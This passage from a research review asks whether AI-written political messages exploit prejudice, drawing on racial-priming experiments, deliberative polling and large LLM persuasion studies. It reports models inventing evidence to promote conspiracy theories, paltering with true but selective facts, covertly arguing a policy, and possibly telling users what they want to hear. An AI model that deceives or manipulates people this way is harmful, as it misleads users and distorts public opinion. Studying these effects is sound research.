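The effect can also work against the speaker. In a 2006 experiment by Ismail White, a newspaper article reported politicians calling for more support for food stamps. When the article described the recipients as "inner city" families, white readers' racial attitudes had a stronger effect on their views of food stamps. Researchers testing AI messages should therefore check whether prejudice moves readers towards the message's conclusion or away from it, because only movement towards it could count as exploitation.

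### A large study finds no difference

Huber and Lapinski (2006), in *The “Race Card” Revisited*, tried to test the theory on a much larger scale, with two experiments and over 6,300 respondents from a national panel. Participants watched advertisements at home. The implicit version of an anti-welfare advertisement showed a black woman on welfare. The explicit version showed the same woman and also singled out black recipients in words. Other participants saw a welfare advertisement with a white woman or an advertisement on another subject.

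People tended to reject the explicit advertisement. But across four policies, the implicit one did no more than the explicit one to strengthen the link between racial resentment and people's policy views, and neither differed significantly from a message without a racial cue. Huber and Lapinski suggested that Mendelberg's samples were too small, local and highly educated to support her conclusions.

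Mendelberg replied in 2008 that a result this far out of line with other research needed explaining. She listed 17 public-opinion studies, with over 5,000 participants in total, in which racial cues had affected opinion. She also gave three reasons why the large experiment might have missed the effect.

Many participants may never have seen an advertisement. Huber and Lapinski had referred readers to an earlier study for their procedures, and in that study technical problems had kept at least 62 percent of the first group from receiving one. If the same thing happened again, a true δ of 10 points would be measured as about 4, because nearly two-thirds of the people counted as viewers would have watched nothing. This objection is serious if the 62 percent figure also applies to the later study, but Mendelberg was assuming that it did.

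She also doubted that viewers had noticed much difference between the advertisements. Huber and Lapinski had tested this by asking whether it was good for democracy that groups ran "these types of ads". Disapproval was only 6 or 7 percentage points higher after the explicit version than after the implicit one. The question is a poor test, because someone who dislikes political advertising in general could answer no after seeing either version.

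The most useful objection for later researchers concerns timing. Huber and Lapinski asked about racial attitudes just before showing the advertisement. Questions about a group can bring feelings about it to mind, just as a message can. Suppose that in the town the prejudice gap in support for the cap is normally 20 points after the plain message and 30 after the hostile one. If a questionnaire about Dalers just beforehand has already pushed the gap to 30 in both groups, the hostile passage will seem to add nothing, and δ will be zero.

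Huber and Lapinski knew of this risk and accepted it, because asking about prejudice after the message may let the message change the answers. Gilliam and Iyengar, who ran the largest of the 17 studies, found that crime reports with a racial cue increased racial resentment among white viewers. Measuring prejudice after such a report would therefore count some people as prejudiced partly because of what they had just watched.

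Huber and Lapinski (2008) answered the critique in *Testing the Implicit-Explicit Model of Racialized Political Communication*. According to Mendelberg's rejoinder, *Racial priming*, they maintained that their research was sound, that hers was flawed, and that they had found priming in one subgroup. They also argued that the literature she cited had little bearing on the difference between implicit and explicit appeals.

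They had a point, because most of the studies on Mendelberg's list compared a racial cue with no racial cue. That comparison can show that cues matter, but not that coded cues work better than open ones. The list is also weaker evidence than its length suggests, since four of the studies had 100 participants or fewer and only one had more than 1,000. Small studies that find nothing are harder to publish, so a run of small positive results may overstate the effect. But a large sample can't fix an experiment in which most people may not have seen the message. The exchange left good reasons to think that racial cues can prime racial attitudes, but much weaker reasons to think the cues must be subtle to do so.

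### When open hostility works too

Later experiments went against the claim that explicit appeals fail. In *The Changing Norms of Racial Political Rhetoric* (2018), Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek ran four nationally representative survey experiments and found that racial attitudes had a large effect on opinion whether the message was implicit or explicit. The theory had assumed that people who notice hostile content will reject it, but many participants recognised it and weren't angered or disturbed.

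*No, You're Playing the Race Card* (2019) reports two more experiments, one from before Donald Trump's rise and one from after his election. For appeals against black Americans, the predicted advantage of implicit messages appeared in neither experiment. A 2021 review, *Evolution of Experiments on Racial Priming*, treated it as an open question whether implicit messages still primed white Americans' racial attitudes at all.

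Valentino and his colleagues described the effect of racial attitudes as both large and stable, and their title refers to the end of racial priming. A stable effect could be a problem for the moderation test. Suppose that feelings about Dalers already settle what most residents think of the cap, so that high- and low-prejudice residents are 60 points apart whichever message they read. Then γ is 60 and δ is zero. The town is full of prejudice, but the test detects no activation by the passage because the prejudice is already fully active. A null result there would mean something different from a null result in a town where nobody dislikes Dalers.

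Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer (2019) found another reason to look beyond a single δ. Their experiment, described in a press report on Brown University's website (2019), involved more than 800 white Americans. They measured participants' racial resentment about two weeks before showing them a message. Each participant then read one of three statements without being told who had made it. The implicit one was Ronald Reagan's criticism of welfare and "inner cities", the explicit one was an openly racist statement about food stamps by the American Freedom Party, and the control was a senator's complaint about warnings of global warming.

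The implicit statement turned some readers against welfare, mainly liberals with high racial resentment. The explicit statement also reduced these liberals' support, but by less. Conservatives, who supported welfare less to begin with, didn't become less supportive after either racial statement. Wetts, writing for the news site TPM, adds that participants overwhelmingly recognised the explicit statement as offensive, so here too, recognising hostility did not stop it from working on some people.

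Wetts and Willer repeated the experiment with gun control in place of welfare. Resentful liberals again responded to the implicit appeal, this time by favouring tighter restrictions. Because support for gun control is usually a liberal position, the result suggests that the racial cue did more than push people to the right.

Wetts says they had not predicted the pattern and that it needs further study. One explanation she offers is that conservatives had already heard so much similar talk about poverty and crime that hearing more made no difference. The way resentment was measured may also contribute. Feldman and Huddy had found that the resentment scale tracked prejudice among liberals but partly reflected principle among conservatives. If so, a high score identifies prejudiced people more reliably among liberals, and a response that depends on prejudice would be easier to detect among them.

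The choice of messages also limits what the welfare experiment can show. Reagan's statement both criticised welfare and alluded to race, while the control statement was about the climate. A resentful liberal who turned against welfare might have been persuaded by the criticism of welfare rather than the allusion to race. Comparing Reagan's statement with a non-racial argument against welfare would have helped to separate these two effects, just as the town needs the plain message with the rent figures.

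### Does it help to call an appeal racial?

*The Race Card* offers some evidence from the 1988 presidential campaign that naming a coded appeal weakens it. Racial attitudes had the least influence on white voters' views of the candidates in the last phase of the campaign, after critics had called the Horton story racist, and Dukakis recovered somewhat in the polls. But in the same period, news reports that had only shown Horton began to mention his race as well. This made the appeal itself more explicit, and survey data can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the criticism.

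Tokeshi and Mendelberg (2015) tested this question experimentally in *Countering Implicit Appeals*. They recruited 766 white Americans online, after a preliminary study with 670. Everyone read about an invented Senate candidate whose rival had attacked him for pardoning a violent criminal. Accompanying photographs showed the candidate and the criminal each as either black or white. Participants rated both candidates, read one of several replies to the attack (or an unrelated story), and rated the candidates again.

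Calling the attack racial helped a white candidate whom the rival had linked to a black criminal, but it did not help a black candidate, whatever the criminal's race. Condemning the attack as divisive without mentioning race helped no candidate. The most consistently effective reply was that the trial judge had recommended the pardon and a bipartisan parole board had unanimously approved it. This justification clearly helped in three of the four racial pairings of candidate and criminal. With a black candidate and a black criminal, its effect was positive but too uncertain to show that it helped. Combining the justification with calling the attack racial helped in all three pairings that involved a black person.

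Encouragingly, facts could repair some of the damage, but the experiment measured how much more participants liked the candidate after the reply, not how much prejudice still affected their opinions. A good justification might win back unprejudiced readers who had disliked the pardon without changing the minds of prejudiced ones.

Tokeshi and Mendelberg ran a moderation test on the original attack to check that it worked as a racial appeal. When both candidates were white, participants tended to prefer the rival, but this preference was weaker among more resentful participants. When either candidate was black, more resentful participants favored the attacked candidate less. But the survey asked about resentment at the end, after participants had read both the attack and the reply. This avoided the problem Mendelberg had found in Huber and Lapinski's experiment but introduced the one Huber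 and Lapinski had been trying to avoid.

### Running the test on AI messages

No experiment seems to have measured people's prejudice, varied the hostile content of AI-written messages, and tested whether the two interact. Researchers who want to run one can learn a lot from the debate over racial appeals.

Researchers should measure prejudice in a separate survey, some time before participants read a message. Mendelberg left several weeks in the Horton experiment and hid the questions about race among dozens of others. Wetts and Willer left about two weeks. It isn't clear how long the gap must be, because Mendelberg's argument about timing rests on general research into question order rather than on an experiment that varied the delay. With a longer gap, more participants drop out and attitudes may really change. The second survey should directly check that participants read their assigned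 message. The sample also has to include enough people who dislike the group, and more people in total than an experiment on average effects would need.

A warning may not solve the problem. If a platform labels the message about the Dalers as an appeal to prejudice, some readers will discount it, but others may have already noticed the hostility and not minded. The experiment should therefore include the label as a condition and estimate δ for it separately. It should do the same for a factual reply about why rents have risen, though a town council defending newcomers is very different from a candidate defending a pardon.

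Everyone assigned to a version of Valentino's advertisement saw the same 30 seconds, but a chatbot adapts to the person it is talking to. If a resident complains about Dalers in the opening exchange, the chatbot may give that resident more hostile content than it gives their neighbour. A large δ could then mean either that prejudiced residents respond more strongly to the same content or that they received more of it. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by using fixed messages. In live conversations, they would have to record how much hostile content each person received, and even then they could not treat the amount as random.

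## Third view: compare the influence with a fair process

Supporters and opponents of the permit cap are unlikely to agree on which messages about it are prejudiced and which are just blunt, and few people would accept a questionnaire that classed them as bigots. But both sides might agree in advance on a fair way to make up one's mind, such as hearing the arguments for and against, checking the facts and talking to people who disagree. Researchers could then compare the opinions residents form after an AI message with those they would form through that process. If the opinions differ, something is probably wrong with the message, whether that is a hostile passage, a coded remark or a misleading rent figure.

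This approach doesn't treat persuasion itself as a fault. A resident who learns something important about housing should change their mind, and a model that never changed anyone's mind would be a poor source of information. It is hard to find a process that people accept whatever their politics and that produces results to compare with the model's influence.

### Deliberative polling

One candidate is deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford University in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials and bring them together, usually for a weekend. They discuss the issues in small groups with a moderator and question experts who disagree with one another. Participants then retake the survey in private. They don't vote or try to reach a consensus, which reduces the pressure to go along with the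 group.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) explains the design partly through Kunda's distinction between accuracy goals and directional goals. People are more likely to aim for accuracy when they expect to justify their judgments to others, and participants in these polls have to give reasons to people who don't share their views. If this works, a resident who wants fewer Dalers should find it harder to accept a weak statistic just because it supports the cap. The briefing materials may also correct false beliefs about Dalers that residents would otherwise reason from.

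In 2019, a poll called America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas to discuss five issues, including immigration. One proposal, close to the Dalers' case, was to increase visas for low-skilled workers in industries that need them, such as agriculture. On a scale from 0 to 10, average support rose from 4.5 to 6.4 among Republicans and from 7.3 to 8.2 among Democrats. A control group of 844 people, who answered the survey but didn't take part, changed very little.

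A supporter of the cap might object that a neutral process shouldn't move people so strongly towards one side. This is partly answered by the briefing materials, which experts with opposing views had vetted. Democrats also became less supportive of some of their own party's causes, with their support for requiring zero-carbon vehicles falling from 6.9 to 6.1. But we can't tell from the results how much prejudice lay behind the original opinions on visas. Some Republicans may have come to think better of immigrants, while others may only have learned how the visas work.

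The outcome can also depend on who is in the discussion group. *Intergroup Contact in Deliberative Contexts* (Kim, Fishkin and Luskin, 2018) examined a poll about Aboriginal people in Australia and another about Roma in Bulgaria, comparing majority participants who had a member of the minority in their group with those who didn't. On a scale from 0 to 100, having an Aboriginal member raised support for formally acknowledging past wrongs by 8 points, and having a Roma member raised support for housing assistance by 10. For two other Australian policies, the difference was too small to rule out chance, perhaps because nearly everyone already supported them.

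A poll on the permit cap might therefore give different results depending on whether Dalers are present. If seasonal workers can't vote in the town, a sample of voters will leave them out. Either version could count as a deliberative poll, so the organisers would have to decide which one to treat as fair, and the two sides might disagree about that too.

### DeliberationBench

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, used the results of four American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023, to test AI models. The polls covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. The researchers recruited 4,088 US participants, asked their opinions on some of the same proposals, and assigned each person at random to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals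 with the model. The rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. The discussions averaged about ten minutes. Nobody told the models to persuade.

Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. The association was statistically significant for proposals on both US political issues (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01). It didn't appear in the control group, which suggests that the content of the discussions was responsible.

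These p-values measure the evidence that some association exists, not how closely the two sets of shifts match. The two shifts could still go in opposite directions on individual proposals. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating any large differences one by one.

The standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary, rose by about 0.1 on the 10-point scale after AI conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 after deliberation in the original polls. The rise wasn't significantly larger than the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so it's unclear whether discussing the proposals with a model spreads opinions out, but there was no sign that it narrows them as deliberation had. The researchers suggest that models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this.

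The spread matters because two processes can produce the same average shift even if prejudice plays a very different role in each. Suppose deliberation would lower every resident's support for the cap by 4 points. A chatbot that agreed with each resident's existing feelings might raise support by 10 points among the 30 percent who dislike Dalers and lower it by 10 points among everyone else. Average support would still fall by 4 points, as it would under deliberation, but the gap between the two groups would grow by 20 points.

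Researchers could detect this by comparing the shifts separately for residents who dislike Dalers and those who don't. Hewitt and colleagues made similar comparisons by political party and by initial opinion and still found the association with deliberation, but they didn't measure prejudice.

The researchers stress that even a match within every group wouldn't prove that people had changed their minds for the same reasons. A chatbot could turn residents against the cap by stirring up contempt for the pensioners who campaign for it, and the comparison would still count in its favour if deliberation would also have reduced support. In their essay about the project, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept that a model might move users the "right" way with faulty arguments or by giving only one side. They also have to assume that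 opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of good influences, such as new information and reflection. They therefore see the benchmark as a warning system. A zero or negative association would be cause for concern, but a high one wouldn't show that a model persuades fairly, and they advise against training models to score well.

The choice of topics is a bigger limitation for studying prejudice. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers wanted recent polls on subjects that hadn't changed much since. They left out immigration, including the 2019 results on visas, because the relevant information had changed. About half of the 65 proposals concern chatbots, and none concerns policy towards a disliked group. Feelings about particular groups may affect opinions on cash benefits or on requiring voters to prove citizenship, but those proposals are very different from a cap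 on permits for Dalers. The positive result is mildly reassuring about tax and energy policy, but it provides very little evidence about subjects where prejudice is likely to matter most. Testing those would require a new poll.

### Truth as the standard

A deliberative poll takes hundreds of people and a weekend, and its results go out of date. Checking whether a message is true takes much less work, and most people accept truth as a standard whatever their politics.

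*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans on whether truth gives a persuader any advantage. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Three experiments used GPT-4o, and the fourth used newer models from four companies. In all but the third experiment, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The table gives the average results for GPT-4o.

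| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 14 points | 12 points |
| Standard | 814 | 12 points | 13 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | under 5 points | 11 points |

When the model was free to make things up, it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it rebutted them, and OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference. Telling it to be accurate cut its power to promote them by more than half and left its power to rebut them almost intact. (Other experiments have found a similar trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy.)

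Part of the drop came from the roughly 15 percent of conversations in which the model didn't really argue for the theory. In some of these, it began by supporting the theory but stopped as it brought in accurate facts. The effect was also much smaller in the conversations where the model kept arguing for the theory. A separate experiment tested the accuracy instruction, and its participants were about eleven years younger on average than those in the first two experiments, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. But the age difference probably doesn't explain the drop, since the effect of arguing against the theories hardly changed.

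Corrections worked well too. After the model argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by about 18 points and ended roughly 6 points below where it started. This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The correction came immediately, and the model delivering it had a full transcript of the first conversation, including the instructions to persuade. Residents who read a campaign leaflet about Dalers would rarely get such a prompt and well-informed correction.

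Some conspiracy theories attack a group, and researchers writing for the ADL, an American organisation that opposes antisemitism, have studied AI conversations about antisemitic ones. But Costello and colleagues didn't measure participants' feelings towards any group, so their results can't show whether false claims are more persuasive to prejudiced people.

### When every fact is true

Even with the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories somewhat. An automated fact-checker rated its claims about 90 out of 100 for accuracy on average, whichever side the model argued. In each of the first three experiments, belief also rose by 8 points or more in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Participants chose which theory to discuss, so some of those conversations may have been about theories with more truth in them. But Costello and colleagues also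 think the model was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

A message about the Dalers could do the same with the true figure that they lived in 40 percent of the damaged flats, which sounds damning for a small minority in the town. Suppose the inspectors visited 60 flats occupied by Dalers and found damage in 20, and visited 40 occupied by other residents and found damage in 30. They then found damage in only a third of the Dalers' flats but three-quarters of the others. Anyone who knew how many flats of each kind they had visited would draw the opposite conclusion.

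The message would pass an accuracy check and could still depend on prejudice. A resident with no ill will towards Dalers might ask where the inspectors had been, while one who dislikes them might see no reason to. The correction that worked so well against conspiracy theories would also have less to rebut, because it was designed for false claims and this message contains none. Readers may not hold the omission against the campaign group. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of biased writing, notes that readers tend to mind cherry-picked facts far less than outright falsehoods.

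There is some evidence that prejudice affects how people receive this kind of fact. The Weizenbaum Institute's *News in action* describes an experiment by Marlene Kunst, a communication researcher in Germany, in which about 260 participants read crime reports that called the suspects German, called them foreign or didn't mention nationality. Xenophobic participants found the reports about foreign suspects particularly credible, while participants with little xenophobia found them less credible than the other reports. Kunst measured trust in the article, not support for a policy.

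Selective facts can also mislead people who have no prejudice. German newspapers often leave out a suspect's origin, and when they do mention it, the suspect is German far less often than in crime statistics. In July 2016 one regional paper, the *Sächsische Zeitung*, announced that it would always state the offender's origin, including when the offender was German. *The Usual Suspects* (Keita, Renault and Valette, 2022) compared the newspaper's distribution area with the rest of Germany, using survey data from 2014 to 2018. Concern about immigration fell where people read the newspaper, mainly because it now identified many more offenders as German. The change persuaded only about 2.6 percent of the people it could have persuaded.

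Keita and colleagues explain this without assuming hostility. Readers can't observe crime rates directly, so they estimate them from the news, and lopsided reporting makes their estimates wrong. The least informed groups, young and low-skilled people, changed their views most, which fits this account. A fair-minded resident could be misled about the Dalers' flats in the same way. One-sidedness is therefore a good reason to call a message unfair, but it doesn't show that the message exploits prejudice.

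### Scoring balance and omission

The best reply in defence of the truth standard is that researchers can check individual claims and also score what a message leaves out and how it presents the rest. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) does this with 160 invented scenarios, each containing three facts for a decision and three against it. A model summarises the six facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as a university that wants more students. Both summaries start from the same facts, so any difference between them lies in the presentation.

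The simplest of their five scores measures selection:

selection = share of favourable facts included − share of adverse facts included

If a message about the cap gave all three facts in favour and one of the three against, it would score 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A neutral summary that included all six would score 0. The difference, about 0.67, is the distortion. The other scores cover how much space each side gets, which facts come first, how many numbers are kept, and whether the wording favours the message's goal. Calling a cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" would affect the wording score, although the figure is correct.

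Across 12 language model versions, having a goal hardly affected which facts the models selected (the largest average distortion was 0.03). It affected the order of the facts more and the wording most, with average distortion in wording ranging from 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Checking only for missing facts would have missed most of the slant.

The low selection scores are not proof that models seldom leave things out. Giannouris and colleagues asked for a summary of six short facts, and including all six is easy. A model writing a campaign message can choose from everything it knows about housing. Somebody also has to decide which facts belong on the list. If nobody lists the number of flats the inspectors visited, the misleading message about damage will look balanced.

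Work on detecting omissions in the news has the same problem. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight common types of omission, including leaving out comparative data, which is exactly what the inspection figures do. But *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, found that models are much better at predicting how readers will interpret a message than at identifying how it misleads, especially when the answer depends on information outside the message. Still, repairs can be short. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), which examined misleading headlines and previews, found that missing background was the main cause and that adding it was often enough to prevent the wrong inference. One sentence about where the inspectors went might also prevent the wrong inference about the Dalers.

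A balance score still describes only the message. Residents who dislike Dalers may skim past the added sentence, or decide that the council chose its flats badly. Researchers could test this by showing some residents the original message and others the repaired one, then comparing the results by level of prejudice. If the added sentence removed the message's effect only among residents who don't dislike Dalers, prejudice would be a plausible explanation. Distrust of the council would be another, so researchers would have to measure that too.

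## Fourth view: AI persuades mainly by supplying information

A language model can produce thirty claims about rents, vacancies and building rates in a few seconds when asked for the best case for the permit cap. On the fourth view, AI persuades mainly by supplying such claims. People change their minds because they learn something, or think they do, and their feelings about Dalers add little. Researchers should therefore check the claims first.

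Supporters of this view can cite much larger AI experiments than supporters of the other three views can, but those experiments were not designed to test for prejudice.

### Counting claims

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with the model for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. The model's task was to persuade them of one of 707 political positions, which the researchers had balanced between left and right. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

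The researchers gave the model one of eight strategies at random for each conversation. In the basic version, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they told it to use stories, to present the issue in terms of the participant's moral values (moral reframing), to draw out the participant's own experiences sympathetically (deep canvassing), or to concentrate on facts and evidence.

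The prompt to use facts and evidence shifted opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. No other strategy beat the basic prompt by more than 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, although both draw on psychological research into what persuades people.

To see whether information explained these results, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. They called the number per conversation "information density". GPT-4o's counts correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (0.87). Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, and each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Across all the combinations of model, training and prompt, information density explained 44 percent of the variation in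 persuasive effect. Among models whose developers had done their final training, it explained 75 percent.

As persuasion rose, accuracy tended to fall. An automated fact-checker rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. But for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, the figure was 62 percent when it was told to use facts and 78 percent with other prompts. The evidence suggests that the falsehoods weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of good ones.

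### AI against champion debaters

If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, it should out-persuade even very skilled people, because nobody can type facts as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 8.2 points more than members of the public.

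The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then made some of the models write replies about as short as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. By then, 43 of the debaters had spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. These coached debaters still lost to the unrestricted AI by 4.1 points but tied with the restricted one.

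The restriction cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. It also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, while their ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by only 7. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers assigned the restriction at random. But the restriction also changed the length and speed of the replies, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of information. And removing two-thirds of the claims reduced the AI's persuasive effect by only about 30 percent. Either the first dozen claims produce most of the effect, or something besides the claims is persuading people.

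A more direct test is to prevent the AI from using facts. *AI can change political opinions*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes a study in which Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots talk to voters in the United States, Canada and Poland about elections. When the chatbots couldn't use facts and evidence, their effect fell by more than half.

The debating study also has a result that is hard to explain by motivated reasoning. Among participants who initially opposed the position they were hearing about, 48 percent ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 percent after talking to the various groups of people. These participants presumably had no wish to be convinced. (Most of the effect faded, though. Among participants who answered a later survey, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months.)

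This evidence doesn't show that people weighed the claims carefully. In the debating study, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of the claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, but these participants inspected them poorly. In this research, "information" means any claim a fact-checker could check, including false ones.

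### Tailoring the message

A campaigner exploiting prejudice would want to know who was prejudiced, so they could show the passage about the Dalers' character only to residents who would welcome it. So if AI messages persuaded largely by exploiting prejudice, models given information about their audience should be much more persuasive than models without it.

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalised messages were only slightly more persuasive than unpersonalised ones. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it, and trained others using nine further details, such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point. They take this as support for theories on which most people respond to a message in much the same way.

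An average gain of 0.43 points could also come from a gain of 4.3 points among a tenth of participants and none among the rest. The models had no direct measure of how participants felt about any group, though some of the written explanations may have revealed it, for example if a resident justified the cap by complaining about Dalers.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailored and generic messages in two experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on education. The education experiment concerned the place of teachers' own political views in the classroom. GPT-4 tried to change each person's opinion in one of four ways:

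- a single generic message
- a single message customised to the person's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it offered no arguments and encouraged the person to find their own reasons to change

Attitudes typically moved by between 2.5 and 4 points. Neither customisation nor conversation did clearly better than the generic message, in a study large enough to detect differences of about 2 points. The motivational interview, which supplied no information, was often the weakest and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. (Hackenburg and colleagues did find that conversation beat a 200-word message, by about 3 points, but their models could use the extra turns to add more claims.)

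Customised messages might have made different arguments from generic ones, which would have made it hard to separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of content. To check, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the core argument of each AI text in one sentence. They then converted the full texts and the summaries into numbers representing their meaning and plotted them. The full texts formed separate clusters for the four methods, but the summaries overlapped heavily. The methods differed in presentation but made largely the same arguments.

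This check makes the experiment a good test of tailored presentation, but it limits what the experiment can show about prejudice. The argument hardly varied in these experiments, whereas someone trying to exploit prejudice would tailor the argument itself, sending rent figures to one resident and an attack on the Dalers to their neighbor.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A chatbot might also work on people's feelings gradually, through remarks they barely notice. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

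Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

Mendelberg's theory of coded appeals suggests that a method people don't notice should be more persuasive. The openness of the single conversation is unlikely to explain its success, because *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. More plausibly, the conversation succeeded because it was devoted to the policy and contained far more argument than the scattered remarks did.

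That explanation fits the fourth view, but it also means that the experiment may have been a weak test of covert influence. The chatbot would seldom have had a chance to promote the policy to someone who mainly asked for recipes and help with spreadsheets, and an economic policy may offer no disliked group to blame. The result is good evidence that people don't absorb a political opinion just by using a slanted chatbot, but weak evidence about whether appealing to hostility would have made the chatbot more persuasive.

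Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Tadepalli (2026), in the LessWrong post *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise found no evidence that the large effects in studies carry over outside them. In the debating study, people typically talked for 14 minutes. Someone might look at a leaflet about the permit cap for a few seconds, which is long enough to take in a slur but not 37 claims. Prejudice could therefore matter more in ordinary campaigning than in the experiments, although this is a guess.

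### What a count of claims leaves out

Counting claims can't separate evidence from prejudice, because a hostile statement about a group is often a fact-checkable claim. Suppose one message about the cap makes twelve claims about rents, and another makes eight about rents and four about damage that Dalers supposedly do. Both have an information density of 12, even if the second wins more votes among residents who dislike Dalers.

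The count also doesn't explain why a reader accepts a claim. When Yousefi and colleagues showed people the same anti-immigrant arguments, the more hostile participants rated them as stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues found that longer lists of claims persuade better, and in the debating study they offer three possible reasons. Each claim may add a little, a long list may suggest that the case is strong, or a long list may be more likely to include the argument that most appeals to a particular person. If the last explanation is right, a message with 37 claims could persuade one resident with a vacancy rate and another with a single line about Dalers, and the researchers would credit both changes to information.

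The 44 percent figure describes differences between experimental conditions, such as one prompt and another. It doesn't mean that information accounts for 44 percent of people's reasons for changing their minds, and it can't show whether different people responded to different claims.

In the 2025 study, persuasion may have depended on more than the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, then used it to choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. The model had learned from earlier conversations what shifted people's opinions, so it could have favoured any feature that worked, whether a good statistic or an appeal to resentment. For the open-source models, selecting replies this way raised persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account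 for about 0.35 points, leaving roughly 2 points unexplained.

This arithmetic is rough, because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing prompts, not replies chosen in this way. The unexplained points could come from clearer writing or more relevant facts as easily as from manipulation. The same arithmetic supports the fourth view in the conditions designed to persuade as much as possible. In those conditions, models made about 17 more claims than average and shifted opinions by 6.5 points more. The extra claims would account for about 5 of those points.

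The choice of topics also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the 707 positions for political balance, not for whether they involved hostility towards a group. In the debating study, the debaters voted for the ten policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively. Debaters probably prefer subjects on which there is plenty to say, so their choice may have favoured information.

### Does the pattern hold for immigration?

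Immigration policy is closer to the Dalers' case, and the pattern seems at first to hold there too. In Argyle and colleagues' immigration experiment, as in the one on education, the generic message did about as well as the customised one. The experiment also measured views close to the town's dispute, including whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants and whether it should be easier for businesses to sponsor visas.

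But every participant received a message against their own view. People who wanted less immigration got arguments for more, and people comparatively favourable to immigration got arguments for restricting it. This was a sensible way to test persuasion, but it meant that the people most likely to dislike immigrants were the least likely to see a message that could exploit that dislike.

PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes another immigration experiment with a similar limitation. Participants heard pro-immigration arguments either from a teacher in a three-minute video or from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which either posed as a human or identified itself as an AI. Experiments like this can show whether information persuades people despite their prejudice. To find out whether prejudice helps a message persuade, researchers would have to give prejudiced people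 a message that agrees with their prejudice.

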